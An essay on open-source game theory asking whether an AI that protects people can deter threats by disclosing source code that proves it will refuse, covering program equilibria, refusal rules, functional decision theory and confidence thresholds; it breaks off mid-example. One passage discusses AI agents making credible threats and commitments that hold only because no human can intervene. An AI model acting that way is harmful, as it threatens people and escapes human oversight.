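# Disclosing source code to prove that an AI will refuse to concede to threats

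## Threats between programs that can read each other

Disclosing source code is a proposed way for an AI system to convince others that it will not give in to threats. In the case considered here, one AI system protects a group of people, and another threatens to harm them unless it gets something it wants, such as money or control of a computer network. A firm policy of refusal should deter such threats, since a threat that gains nothing is hardly worth making, but only if the threatening system knows about the policy beforehand. A system that keeps its refusal policy secret faces as many threats as one that concedes, and the people it protects suffer the harm when it refuses.

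Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI safety* that people can only partly read each other's intentions, from cues such as a voice or a face. When they need others to trust a commitment, they resort to contracts, treaties and audits, which take more effort. Programs have another option, because one program can receive another's full source code before either acts. Open-source game theory studies games played under these conditions. Most of its results concern cooperation, but the same tools apply to threats.

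### The threat game

A small two-player game shows the difficulty. The threatener decides whether to make a threat, and the target decides whether to concede or refuse if a threat comes. Each cell below lists the threatener's payoff first and the target's second.

| | Target concedes | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener threatens | 4, −4 | −1, −10 |
| Threatener refrains | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

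To "threaten" here means to make a threat and carry it out if the target refuses. This assumption favours the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which extortion works, describes a longer game in which the threatener decides whether to threaten and how much to demand, the target decides whether to give in, and the threatener then decides whether to follow through. At the last step, a threatener with these payoffs and no concern for its reputation would back down, because carrying out the threat would lower its payoff by 1 and bring it nothing. The threat game omits that step, so the target cannot hope that the threat is a bluff.

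In the essay's example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. According to the essay, extortion works best when the threatener can gain much more than it can lose and when the threat hurts the target far more than the threatener. Alice can gain twice what she risks, and pressing the button would cost Bob twenty times as much as it costs her. In the threat game the two ratios are 4 and 10 (author's own working), so the threatener there also has good reason to be tempted.

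Before any threat is made, the target wants to be an agent that refuses, because a threatener that expects refusal does better not to threaten, and the target then gets 0. Once threatened, the target can get only −4 by conceding or −10 by refusing, so a threatener that thinks one step ahead expects it to concede, whatever it said earlier. Merely announcing that it will refuse does little to change this, because the target will have reason to break its word once it is threatened, and a target that secretly intends to concede has just as much reason to make the announcement. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that both sides have an interest in signalling resolve whatever their real policies, so a rational listener should go by the strength of the signal.

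One ordinary way to strengthen the signal is to make conceding worse for the target. The essay mentions people who declare in public that they will never give in, so that they would lose their credibility if they did, and it cites the public policy of the United States on ransom demands from terrorists. In the threat game, the added penalty for conceding would have to exceed 6 for refusal to become the better reply to a threat (author's own working), and the target would suffer that penalty whenever it conceded anyway. Disclosing source code does not change the payoffs. It is meant to show the threatener that a rule already determines the target's response, so the target will not make a fresh choice when the threat arrives.

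### The same game played by programs

A game is defined by its players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. In open-source game theory, the game whose actions the programs choose is called the base game. When the base game is the threat game, the threatener chooses whether to threaten, and the target chooses how to respond if threatened.

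A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player gains by switching alone. The threat game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the threatener threatens and the target concedes. In the other, the threatener refrains and the target is ready to refuse. The second is fragile because the target loses nothing by being ready to refuse as long as no threat comes, but would do better to concede if one did (author's own working).

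In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. In the standard description, given in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each program takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action, and the combination of actions determines the payoffs. For the threat game, a threatener might submit a program that threatens if the target's program would concede to it and refrains otherwise. Against that program, a target that always concedes gets −4 and a target that always refuses gets 0 (author's own working). The target's choice therefore determines whether a threat comes, whereas it had no influence on this in the base game.

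If only the target discloses its code, the situation resembles a Stackelberg game, which economists have long studied. In such a game, one player moves first, anticipating that the other will see the move and choose its own best response. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who works on games between programs, draws the comparison in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. His example is an auctioneer who publishes the algorithm that will pick the winner. The target of a threat wants to be in the auctioneer's position, setting its rule first so that the threatener has to adapt to it.

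A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. The target that always refuses and the threatener that threatens only targets that would concede form such a pair. Both get 0. The threatener would get −1 from any program that threatened this target, and the target already has its best possible payoff. Unfortunately, a threatener that always threatens and a target that always concedes also form a program equilibrium, because a target that switched to refusal would fall from −4 to −10 (author's own working). More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if two fixed actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the two programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium. They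 state this for games in which both players have the same actions, but the argument does not depend on that.

So the theory shows that readable code can support deterrence, but not whether it will. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches the same view less formally, concluding that it is unclear which side visible source code favours. When both agents can simulate each other perfectly, the target might refuse and the threatener, foreseeing this, might make no threat. According to the essay, it is just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to following through and the target, foreseeing that, gives in.

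Much therefore depends on commitment. A player commits by binding itself in advance to an action, or to a rule for choosing one, so that it will follow through even if deviating later looks better. The target in the threat game commits if something fixes its refusal before the threatener moves. Duclaux and colleagues treat programs as commitment devices that the players can inspect, and they include model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions alongside software. Commitments that depend on what others do predate the theory. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. Such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, so a commitment may benefit those who make it at the expense of others.

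An AI that makes threats can also disclose its source code, to prove that it will carry them out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments may also allow credible threats. Ransomware, for instance, becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. The report adds that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises earlier work on agents that can give up some payoff to simulate each other. It notes that simulation can help cooperation where distrust is the only barrier, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

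Two players have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In the threat game, the target's refusal is common knowledge if the threatener knows that the target will refuse, the target knows that the threatener knows this, the threatener knows that, and so on. Game theory usually assumes common knowledge of the players' rationality. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) instead assumes that the players know each other's algorithms. The rules of a program game provide that knowledge by giving each program the other's text as input, but outside the model the target has to provide it.

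### Programs that refer to themselves, and programs that never stop

The threatener's program described above threatens if the target's program would concede *to it*. To work out whether the target would concede, it has to feed its own text to the target's program. A program can obtain its own text even though it cannot store a full copy of itself, since any text stored inside a program is shorter than the whole program.

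Howard solved the puzzle with a short algorithm in plain English. It consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The algorithm checks that the first part of the candidate text matches the quoted passage and that the rest is a copy of that first part in quotation marks. The quoted passage covers only half of the algorithm, but it is enough to rebuild the whole. Howard also wrote a working version in BASIC, in which eighteen lines of instructions appear again as eighteen lines of stored data. The program compares its input with the stored lines twice, once as they stand and once with the word DATA in front of each.

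The trick is quite general. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, to prove that programs with the required self-reference exist without constructing one. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, simply gives the programming language a term, MY PROGRAM, that stands for the program's own text. He traces the possibility to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

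The harder problem is ensuring that both programs stop. Suppose that the threatener's program runs the target's program to see what it does, and the target's program does the same. Each run starts another run inside it, and neither program ever produces an action. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives the classic argument that no program can always predict whether its opponents will stop. If one could, it would be possible to write an opponent that consults the prediction about itself and does the opposite. As Howard remarks, players who know each other's algorithms cannot necessarily forecast each other's moves.

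A game needs an action from every player, so each version of the theory has some way to guarantee one. Howard requires every program to answer within a set time or a set number of steps. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program stops. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs in which each one stops when it receives any other as input. Rubinstein lets programs run forever but assigns each player a default action in case its program gives no valid answer, an assumption he calls arbitrary.

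The outcome of the threat game would depend heavily on each player's default, the action assigned to it if its program never halts. Rubinstein shows that if the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, each player has a program that is a best response to every opposing program. This program simulates the opponent and, if the opponent halts, chooses the best reply. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other forever, and both players end up with their defaults. If the defaults are to refrain and to refuse, both players get 0. If they are to threaten and to concede, the threatener gets 4 and the target gets −4 (author's own working). A target that writes its own code can at least make refusal the action it takes when its analysis runs out of time.

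### Where the idea came from

Several people came up with program games independently. Preston McAfee described them in 1984 in an unpublished paper on computability in economic decisions. Howard published his article in 1988 and learned of McAfee's paper only shortly before his own went to print. He credited the economist Ken Binmore with suggesting the study of players who wear the code numbers of their own programs on their foreheads. Rubinstein included a "Turing machine game" in his 1998 book on the limits of rational choice. Tennenholtz named program equilibrium in 2004 and proved which payoffs such equilibria can reach. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

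These papers were all written with the Prisoner's Dilemma in mind, the game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Tennenholtz's illustration, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. The early papers share a simple solution, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Readable code lets both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma improve on mutual defection, but in the threat game the threatener would prefer the target to concede, so it has no stake in helping the target's disclosure succeed.

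Oesterheld came closer to the subject of threats in the February 2026 AXRP interview, while discussing work that treats institutions as players whose laws and constitutions are partly open to view. He gave "We don't negotiate with terrorists" as an example of a commitment that resembles an algorithm, and said that such a line is "in the source code of a country in some sense." He took this as some evidence that AI systems could become similarly transparent. The comparison is helpful, but a slogan like this is still an announcement, and a hostage-taker who reads it cannot check whether the country will follow it once there are hostages. An AI system might be able to offer that check if several conditions hold.

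### From disclosure to deterrence

Each of the following conditions depends on different facts, and if any one fails, the target may be no better off than if it had just announced that it would refuse.

1. The target needs a refusal rule that picks out threats and rejects them. This is less simple than it sounds, because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same payoff structure. A target that turned down every demand would lose its honest trading partners along with its extortionists.
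2. The threatener has to be sure enough of the refusal that a chance of gaining 4 no longer outweighs the risk of losing 1.
3. It has to be able to draw that confidence from the code, by proving something about it or by running it, with no more effort than it is willing to spend. Levine points out that current training methods produce systems whose reasoning their own engineers often cannot understand. Duclaux and colleagues add that in most practical settings players have only partial access to one another; an outsider may, for instance, be able to put questions to a deployed model without seeing its weights.
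4. The code on show must be the code that decides. A flawless refusal rule in a published file deters nobody if another program, or a human with an override, answers the threat.
5. Disclosure must not give away more than it saves. Source code that proves a refusal may also reveal what the target values and where its defences are weak.
6. The threatener has to read the code before it commits itself, and its decision has to depend on what it reads. An unconditional threatener threatens, and carries out the threat if refused, whatever the target's code contains. A target that keeps to its rule against such an opponent gets −10.

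## Stating the refusal rule

Someone has to write a refusal rule before the target can disclose it. The rule has to distinguish threats from other demands and specify how often the target refuses the demands it classifies as threats.

### What counts as a threat

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) treated blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, influencing other people's choices by threats. That description is too broad for a refusal rule because it covers police as well as kidnappers. Writers on extortion have proposed several ways to narrow it.

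The most common proposal compares the outcome with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the threatener had made no demand. *Extortion and trade negotiations* turns this into a list of conditions. The target's surrender must be the threatener's best outcome and must leave the target worse off than the baseline. Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than either the baseline or backing down, and must leave the target worse off than the baseline. This last condition separates extortion from trade, because a seller who walks away from a deal only returns the buyer to the baseline. If the baseline is the outcome 0, 0, the threat game meets every condition that applies to it (author's own working).

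The baseline is hard to choose. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* imagines a bystander who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. If the baseline is that the bystander does nothing, this is a trade, and the child's parents should be glad of it. Most people would call it extortion, because they think the bystander ought to save the child for free. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of the opposite problem. A law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency is technically extortion for an egoist who would otherwise walk past, although nearly everyone benefits from it.

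Two sides can also sincerely disagree about the baseline. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Americans' baseline was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' was a world in which countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each side could see the other as making the threats. Negotiators exploit this ambiguity, for example by warning that they may be unable to control their own army once it arrives. This presents the harm as something that will happen by itself unless the other side helps prevent it.

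Another proposal counts a harm as a threat only if the threatener would do it because it expects to extract something. The same discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* contains a version that doesn't refer to motives and depends instead on what the other player would do if it believed that the target could not respond to incentives at all. A bystander who demands payment to save a drowning child is extorting the parents if he would have saved the child under that belief, and offering them a trade if he would have let the child drown. The test is relevant to deterrence because a refusal can only prevent harms that depend on the hope of payment. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments wants its money back, but it would do the same to a borrower who could not respond to incentives, so the test does not count the repossession as a threat.

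The purpose test gives an awkward result for a man who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave one alone. Because he would blow it up anyway, the test does not count his demand as a threat, though almost anyone would. The test may still give the right advice. If the threatener in the threat game got 1 from doing the harm instead of −1, it would harm any target that did not pay, and a target that refused would get −10 when it could have had −4 (author's own working). But as the commenter who proposed the test saw, players then have an incentive to become sadistic so that their threats look like offers. A target might also refuse anyone who acquired such tastes in order to profit from them, but it would then need to know how the threatener acquired its tastes.

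A program cannot simply test whether a harm is "on purpose", because neither the message it receives nor the threatener's code, if it sees that too, contains a variable that records the purpose. The program could try to work out what the threatener would have done to a target that ignores incentives, for instance by running the threatener's code against an altered copy of itself. But an extortionist could submit code that does the harm in that case too, and the code would not show why someone wrote it that way. The baseline is also hard to establish, since the world without the demand did not happen once a demand has arrived. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* asks how anyone could tell extortion from trade by the payoffs that remain. The paper tentatively suggests that "blackmail" is just how it feels from the inside when the mind has already decided not to cooperate. If so, the advice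 to refuse blackmail relies mostly on an intuition that nobody has written down, and a program would need that intuition spelled out.

A fair-split test refuses any offer that gives the target less than a fair share, so it doesn't require judging the other side's motives. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* applies his method to pay talks. The test would catch the bystander at the pond if everyone agrees that $1,000 is an unfair price. It would also catch what *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* calls brinksmanship, a threat to abandon a good deal unless the terms improve. A test that only compares an offer with no deal can miss such a threat. But the fair-split test also rejects honest partners who have a different idea of fairness, and it can reject offers that are worth taking. One commenter on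 the blackmail essay recalls that nineteenth-century railways fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches to sell more second-class tickets. A passenger who refused every deliberately worsened offer would have given up third-class travel even when the trip was worth the fare.

The fair-split test also needs a baseline. If the target in the threat game measures gains from the point where the threatener carries out the threat, then conceding gains the threatener 5 and the target 6, so the target gets slightly more than half of the total gain (author's own working). The split looks unfair only if the target measures gains from 0, 0.

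A less ambitious rule seems more practical for code. Several commenters on the blackmail essay conclude that people want a trader to choose them and a threatener to choose someone else. Developers could therefore ask, for each kind of demand, whether the target would be better off if everyone knew that it refused. They could do this in advance and write a list of harms into the code, such as attacks on the people the target protects or publication of their stolen records. The target would never give anyone anything in return for not causing those harms. *Extortion and trade negotiations* offers some support for this approach, arguing that settling on a baseline matters more than settling on exactly the right one. Once people know the baseline, they can adjust to it. The list would be crude, and threateners would look for harms that it leaves out. Each exception added to deal with them makes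 the code harder to reason about.

### How often to refuse

The simplest policy is never to concede, but it gives the worst result whenever someone threatens the AI anyway. Yudkowsky's alternative is to concede sometimes, but rarely enough that making a threat is not worthwhile.

He explains it with the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose that an even split is fair and the proposer tries to keep $6. Under the rule in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 it would have got from offering an even split, but the responder still gets $4 most of the time. If the proposer tries to keep $7, the probability should be somewhat below 5/7, so that trying to keep more earns the proposer less on average.

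The same method works for threats. Its supporters illustrate it with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If they crash, each gets −100. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. If one driver commits to driving on and the other swerves with probability c, the committed driver expects 5c − 100(1 − c), or 105c − 100. This is less than 2 as long as c is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. At 97%, the committed driver expects 1.85 and would have done better to accept the coin toss. The other driver expects about −4, whereas a driver who never swerved against this opponent would get −100 every time.

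In the threat game, the baseline payoff is 0. If the target concedes with probability c, the threatener expects 4c − (1 − c), or 5c − 1, so it does worse than the baseline by threatening when c is below 20%. Conceding sometimes benefits the target only slightly. If it concedes 19% of the time, it expects −8.86 when threatened anyway, compared with −10 if it never concedes (author's own working).

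The two games differ so much because a crash is terrible for the driver who threatens it, while carrying out the threat in the threat game costs only 1. If a concession gains the threatener G over the baseline, and carrying out the threat costs it L, then the target can concede with any probability below L/(G + L) without making the threat profitable. In the example of Alice and Bob from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where Alice demands $1,000 and pressing the button costs her $500, Bob could concede just under one time in three (author's own working).

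The essay also covers a case where Bob can retaliate by pressing a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it once she carries out her threat, carrying it out costs her $2,500, and he could give in up to five times in seven without making threats worthwhile (author's own working). However, Bob then loses $11,000 instead of $10,000 when Alice carries out her threat. According to the essay, other agents may also be unable to tell preparations to retaliate from preparations to make threats.

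All these figures assume that the target knows the threatener's payoffs. If the concession were worth 5 to the threatener instead of 4, a target that conceded 19% of the time would be worth threatening, because the threatener's expected payoff would be 0.14. A target that never concedes deters the threatener however much a concession would be worth (author's own working). Some commenters on *Probabilistic Negotiation* have a related worry that publishing the chance of acceptance encourages optimists to make a low offer and hope it is accepted.

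The threatener must also be able to check the randomisation. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its author's trial of the method at work. The author told a manager that the chance of staying with the company would be 100% after the best performance rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, the die came up 6, and the author stayed. The manager did not see the roll, though the author had offered to hash a random seed. This means publishing a short fingerprint of the seed in advance, which doesn't reveal the seed but lets anyone check it later.

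An extortionist would be less trusting than that manager. Once threatened, a target would rather concede than suffer the harm, so it has a motive to misreport a draw that requires it to refuse. A threatener that suspects this will expect more concessions than the published 19%. But the threatener must not learn the draw too early. If the disclosed code contained the seed, the threatener could work out when the target would concede and threaten it only then, gaining 4 each time at no risk (author's own working). A target that never concedes has no draw to hide or prove. That simplicity seems worth more than the 1.14 it gives up when payoffs are like those of the threat game, though never conceding would be very hard to defend when they are like those of Chicken.

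### Whether it is rational to refuse

Under either policy, the rule will sometimes require the target to refuse even though conceding would harm it less. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would refuse in those cases.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend refusal in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their example, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts, with perfect accuracy, that the victim will pay.

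Under causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice, an agent compares the effects that each act would cause. The program is already running when the letter arrives, so the agent pays $1,000 to save $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, which makes the agent a good target. Under functional decision theory, the agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and considers how the world would look if that procedure gave a different output. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure. If the procedure outputs "pay", the agent almost certainly receives the letter and loses $1,000, but if it outputs "refuse", the agent almost certainly never receives a letter. So the agent refuses, even if it has already received the letter.

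The theory recommends refusing only when refusing prevents enough threats. Suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses $900 on average, which is still better than a certain loss of $1,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent should pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as an example of such a rate, apparently a slip for 0.11%.) The limit is much higher in the threat game. If a target that concedes is always threatened, a target that refuses does better as long as it is threatened less than 40% of the time (author's own working).

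In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this kind of advice insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz argues that it is irrelevant that refusers seldom receive such demands, because this victim has received one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits he cannot prove this from premises the other side would accept.

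Defenders of the theory usually reply that the bad case hardly ever happens. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn discusses a blackmailer who has only one chance in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) of picking a victim who will not pay, and argues that an agent should not give up the benefits of refusing because of such an unlikely outcome. Schwarz grants that purely selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he does not think this is the right test. He would compare how agents do in each decision problem, however they came to be in it. By that test, someone who already faces a demand does better by paying.

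A reader suggested a different reply to Schwarz in the comments, that the person who seems to face the blackmail may be a hypothetical version whom the blackmailer is imagining to make her prediction. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. A program can be less sure of this, because if the threatener tests the target by running its code, the code receives the same input in the test as in a real threat. A refusal during the test may prevent the threat, so even an agent that considers only what its acts cause may have a reason to refuse.

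Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "rational". *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* accepts that some kinds of agent do better on average but holds that decision theory is about which choices are rational. A commenter replies that he would rather be better off than be able to call himself rational. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* offers more useful terms, distinguishing strategies that are optimal ex ante, before the agent knows which situation it will face, from those that are optimal ex post, given how things turned out. Under these definitions, refusing to concede can be optimal ex ante even when it is a mistake ex post.

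Anyone who discloses source code is choosing before a threat is made, and at that stage the two camps mostly agree. Yudkowsky and Soares note that causal decision theorists would gladly pay to bind themselves to refuse blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) mentions a similar case, in which an agent pays for the chance to commit itself to refusing because someone is about to steal its source code. Schwarz also thinks it reasonable to ask what decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, though he adds that the answer depends on the environment. An engineer would be unwise to build in functional decision theory if someone were determined to punish agents that use it, and an unconditional threatener would cause a similar problem for a refusal rule.

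A fixed rule that returns "refuse" whenever a demand is on the list avoids a problem faced by an agent that reasons its way to refusal with functional decision theory. Such an agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output other than its actual one. Schwarz objects that there is no good account of how to reason from an impossible supposition like this, and *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that working out what follows from one is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The dispute still matters if the target can reconsider its rule, because a target persuaded by Schwarz would drop the rule as soon as a threat arrived.

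Conceding at random would also somewhat weaken Schwarz's example. In the case of the two incriminated parties, a blackmailer whose victim paid 999 times out of 1,000 would still lose $1 on average per attempt (author's own calculation), so a very small chance of refusal is enough to deter blackmail. In the threat game, deterrence requires a chance of refusal above 80%, because the threatener has little to lose.

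### When the harm falls on others

Schwarz suggests changing what an agent wants as another way to make it resist blackmail. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse, and the refusal is rational under causal decision theory. That might suit an agent that suffers the consequences itself, but if an AI protects a group of people, they would suffer the consequences of its pride.

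The threat game gives the target a single payoff for each outcome, so it doesn't show whether a protector refuses because of a binding rule or because it cares little about the people it protects. Suppose that conceding costs the protector 4 from its own budget, while refusing causes the people a loss of 10, which the protector multiplies by some weight when it makes decisions. It prefers to refuse a threat if ten times the weight is less than 4. A protector with a weight below 0.4 will therefore refuse without a rule, and a threatener that knows this has no reason to threaten it. A protector that counts the people's losses in full prefers to concede, so it needs a binding rule to refuse (author's own working). Source code that proved a protector would refuse by showing its indifference would deter threats, but the people it protects might reasonably want a different protector.

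They may also disagree with the protector about the policy. If they would bear the whole cost of a concession, they should favour refusal as long as threats still reach a refusing protector less than 40% of the time. If they would bear only half the cost, the limit falls to 20%. If somebody else pays the entire ransom, they gain nothing from refusal in the threat game and would always prefer the protector to concede (author's own working). Families of hostages are often in this position when a government refuses to pay.

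The case for refusal is stronger when more than one threat is possible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000, because it encourages others to make demands. Schwarz excluded this effect by assuming that the victim would never face blackmail again, but an AI that looks after many people for a long time can hardly assume that. In another example from the same essay, Alice's button would take $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If the ten did not coordinate, she could threaten them one at a time with impunity. If she threatened them all at once, each would be tempted to hold out and hope that the others paid. A protector that decides for all ten avoids both problems.

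A refusal rule can also make one person suffer for the benefit of the rest. For example, suppose a protector of 100 people faces one possible threat a year, which would cause one of them a loss of 10. If it always concedes and they share the loss from conceding, each loses 0.04 a year. If it always refuses and one threat in ten is still made, the average loss falls to 0.01 a year, but roughly once a decade one person loses 10 (author's own calculation). Everyone could sensibly agree to the refusal rule before knowing who that person will be. The person a threatener picks has the same complaint as Schwarz's victim, but did not make the decision to refuse.

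## How sure the rival must be, and of what

In the threat game, disclosing a refusal rule deters the threatener only if the threatener ends up more than 80% sure that the AI will refuse. Raising the threatener's confidence from 10% to 75% therefore does not stop the threat, but raising it further to 81% does (author's own working).

The threatener needs this confidence only in the narrow claim that this target will refuse this threat. It doesn't need to know the target's values, and it learns little of use from hearing that the target hates giving in. A high average rate of refusal does not protect the target either. If the target's code refuses 19 out of 20 kinds of threat, a threatener that discovers the remaining kind will make that threat and gain 4 every time (author's own working).

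### Thresholds for the threatener and the target

Several small doubts can together bring the threatener's confidence in refusal below a threshold of 80%. Suppose that the threatener is 90% sure that it has understood the code and, independently, 90% sure that the code is in control, and that it expects a concession if it is wrong about either. It is then 81% confident of refusal, which is just enough to deter it. If it also sees a 10% chance that a human will step in and concede, its confidence drops to about 73%, and the threat becomes worth making (author's own working).

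How strong the evidence from the disclosure must be also depends on what the threatener believed before. If it thought that one target in five would refuse, the odds of refusal were 1 to 4, and they must rise above 4 to 1, or 80%. A target that refuses must therefore be more than sixteen times as likely to produce the disclosure as one that concedes. If refusing targets could always produce convincing code and conceding targets could do so one time in ten, the threatener's confidence would reach only 71% (author's own working).

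For the target, refusing beats conceding only if fewer than 40% of the threats still come, so disclosure has to deter more than 60% of the rivals who would otherwise make them. If 30% of those rivals never read the code, disclosure has to deter about 86% of the rest. If 40% never read it, refusing cannot beat conceding, however convincing the code is (author's own working).

The two thresholds interact when threateners differ. Suppose half of them gain 4 from a concession, the other half gain 9, and each loses 1 by carrying out a threat. The first group holds back if it is more than 80% sure of refusal, while the second must be more than 90% sure. Code that leaves everyone 85% sure therefore deters only the first group, so a target that refuses gets −5 on average and would have done better to concede (author's own working).

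All of this assumes that the threatener can tell one target from another. *Blackmail, continued* describes prosecutors who threaten defendants with enormous sentences to make them plead guilty to lesser charges. Defendants who refuse may still receive the enormous sentence, because punishing them keeps others pleading guilty. One commenter imagines 10 agents with a firm policy of refusal among 1,000 without one and concludes that the 10 are still vulnerable. In the threat game, a threatener that could not tell the members of that group apart would expect to gain about 3.95 from each threat, and refusers would have to make up more than 80% of the group before it stopped making threats (author's own working).

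Another commenter replies that refusers can protect themselves, however few or many they are, if they can credibly show that they are refusers. But the threatener must also be able to show everyone else that it can tell refusers from other targets. Otherwise the others may see it spare a refuser and start refusing too. If the threatener expects to lose more than 1 from this, it will carry out its threat even against a target that is certain to refuse (author's own working). Code that anyone can read helps a little, since onlookers can see why the threatener spared that target.

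### How many levels of knowledge

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that equilibrium does not require common knowledge of the players' strategies, though writers on game theory have often assumed that it does. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows that the others know this. For two players who are unsure of each other's choices, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. The paper's results assume common knowledge only when there are three or more players, and then only of what the players expect of one another.

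A threatener that reads the code before deciding needs to know only that the target will refuse. It doesn't need to know the target's payoffs, because the code determines the response. The target doesn't need to know whether anyone has read its code, because a program that always refuses will do so either way.

The target loses 10 instead of 4 when it refuses a threatener that hasn't read the code, and the refusal does nothing to deter that threatener. The target could avoid the extra loss by refusing only threateners that have confirmed they read the code, but then a threatener could read the code, send no confirmation, and collect 4. Automatic confirmations would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the threatener's system confirms automatically, the target's system replies automatically, and each message has the same small chance of getting lost. If the threatener receives no reply, its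 confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, so it gives refusal a probability below 50% and threatens (author's own working).

When deciding whether to disclose its source code, the target may also need to know what the threatener will learn from it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) describes a similar case in a card game. A partner who knows one player's strategy can infer from her move which card she holds. She can make the move safely only if she also knows that the partner will draw this conclusion. Similarly, if disclosure would harm the target, for example by exposing its weaknesses, the target wants to know beforehand that the threatener will understand the code.

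A group of targets may also need common knowledge that enough of them will refuse. If a threatener cannot tell its targets apart, each target has reason to refuse only if enough others will too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes a model by Michael Chwe with the same structure. Four people will each join a revolt only if at least three take part, and each knows how willing their direct contacts are. If they stand in a square and talk only to their two neighbours, everyone knows of three willing people, counting themselves, but nobody knows that the others know this, so nobody revolts. If three of them all talk to one another, those three have common knowledge of their willingness and can revolt.

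### The electronic mail game

Many levels of knowledge can be much less useful than common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) gives an example. In the encyclopedia's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat together at whichever of two restaurants, A or B, their favourite chef is working in. He is at A with probability 51% and at B with probability 49%. Each gets 2 if they meet where he is and 0 if they meet at the other restaurant. Going to B alone gives −4 because of the parking fee, while going to A alone gives 0.

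Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost. Every message that arrives gives the two another level of knowledge that the chef is at B.

They still never go to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* shows this by induction:

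1. If the chef is at A, Lizzi goes to A.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is probably at A, since the alternative is that he is at B and the first message got lost. She goes to A.
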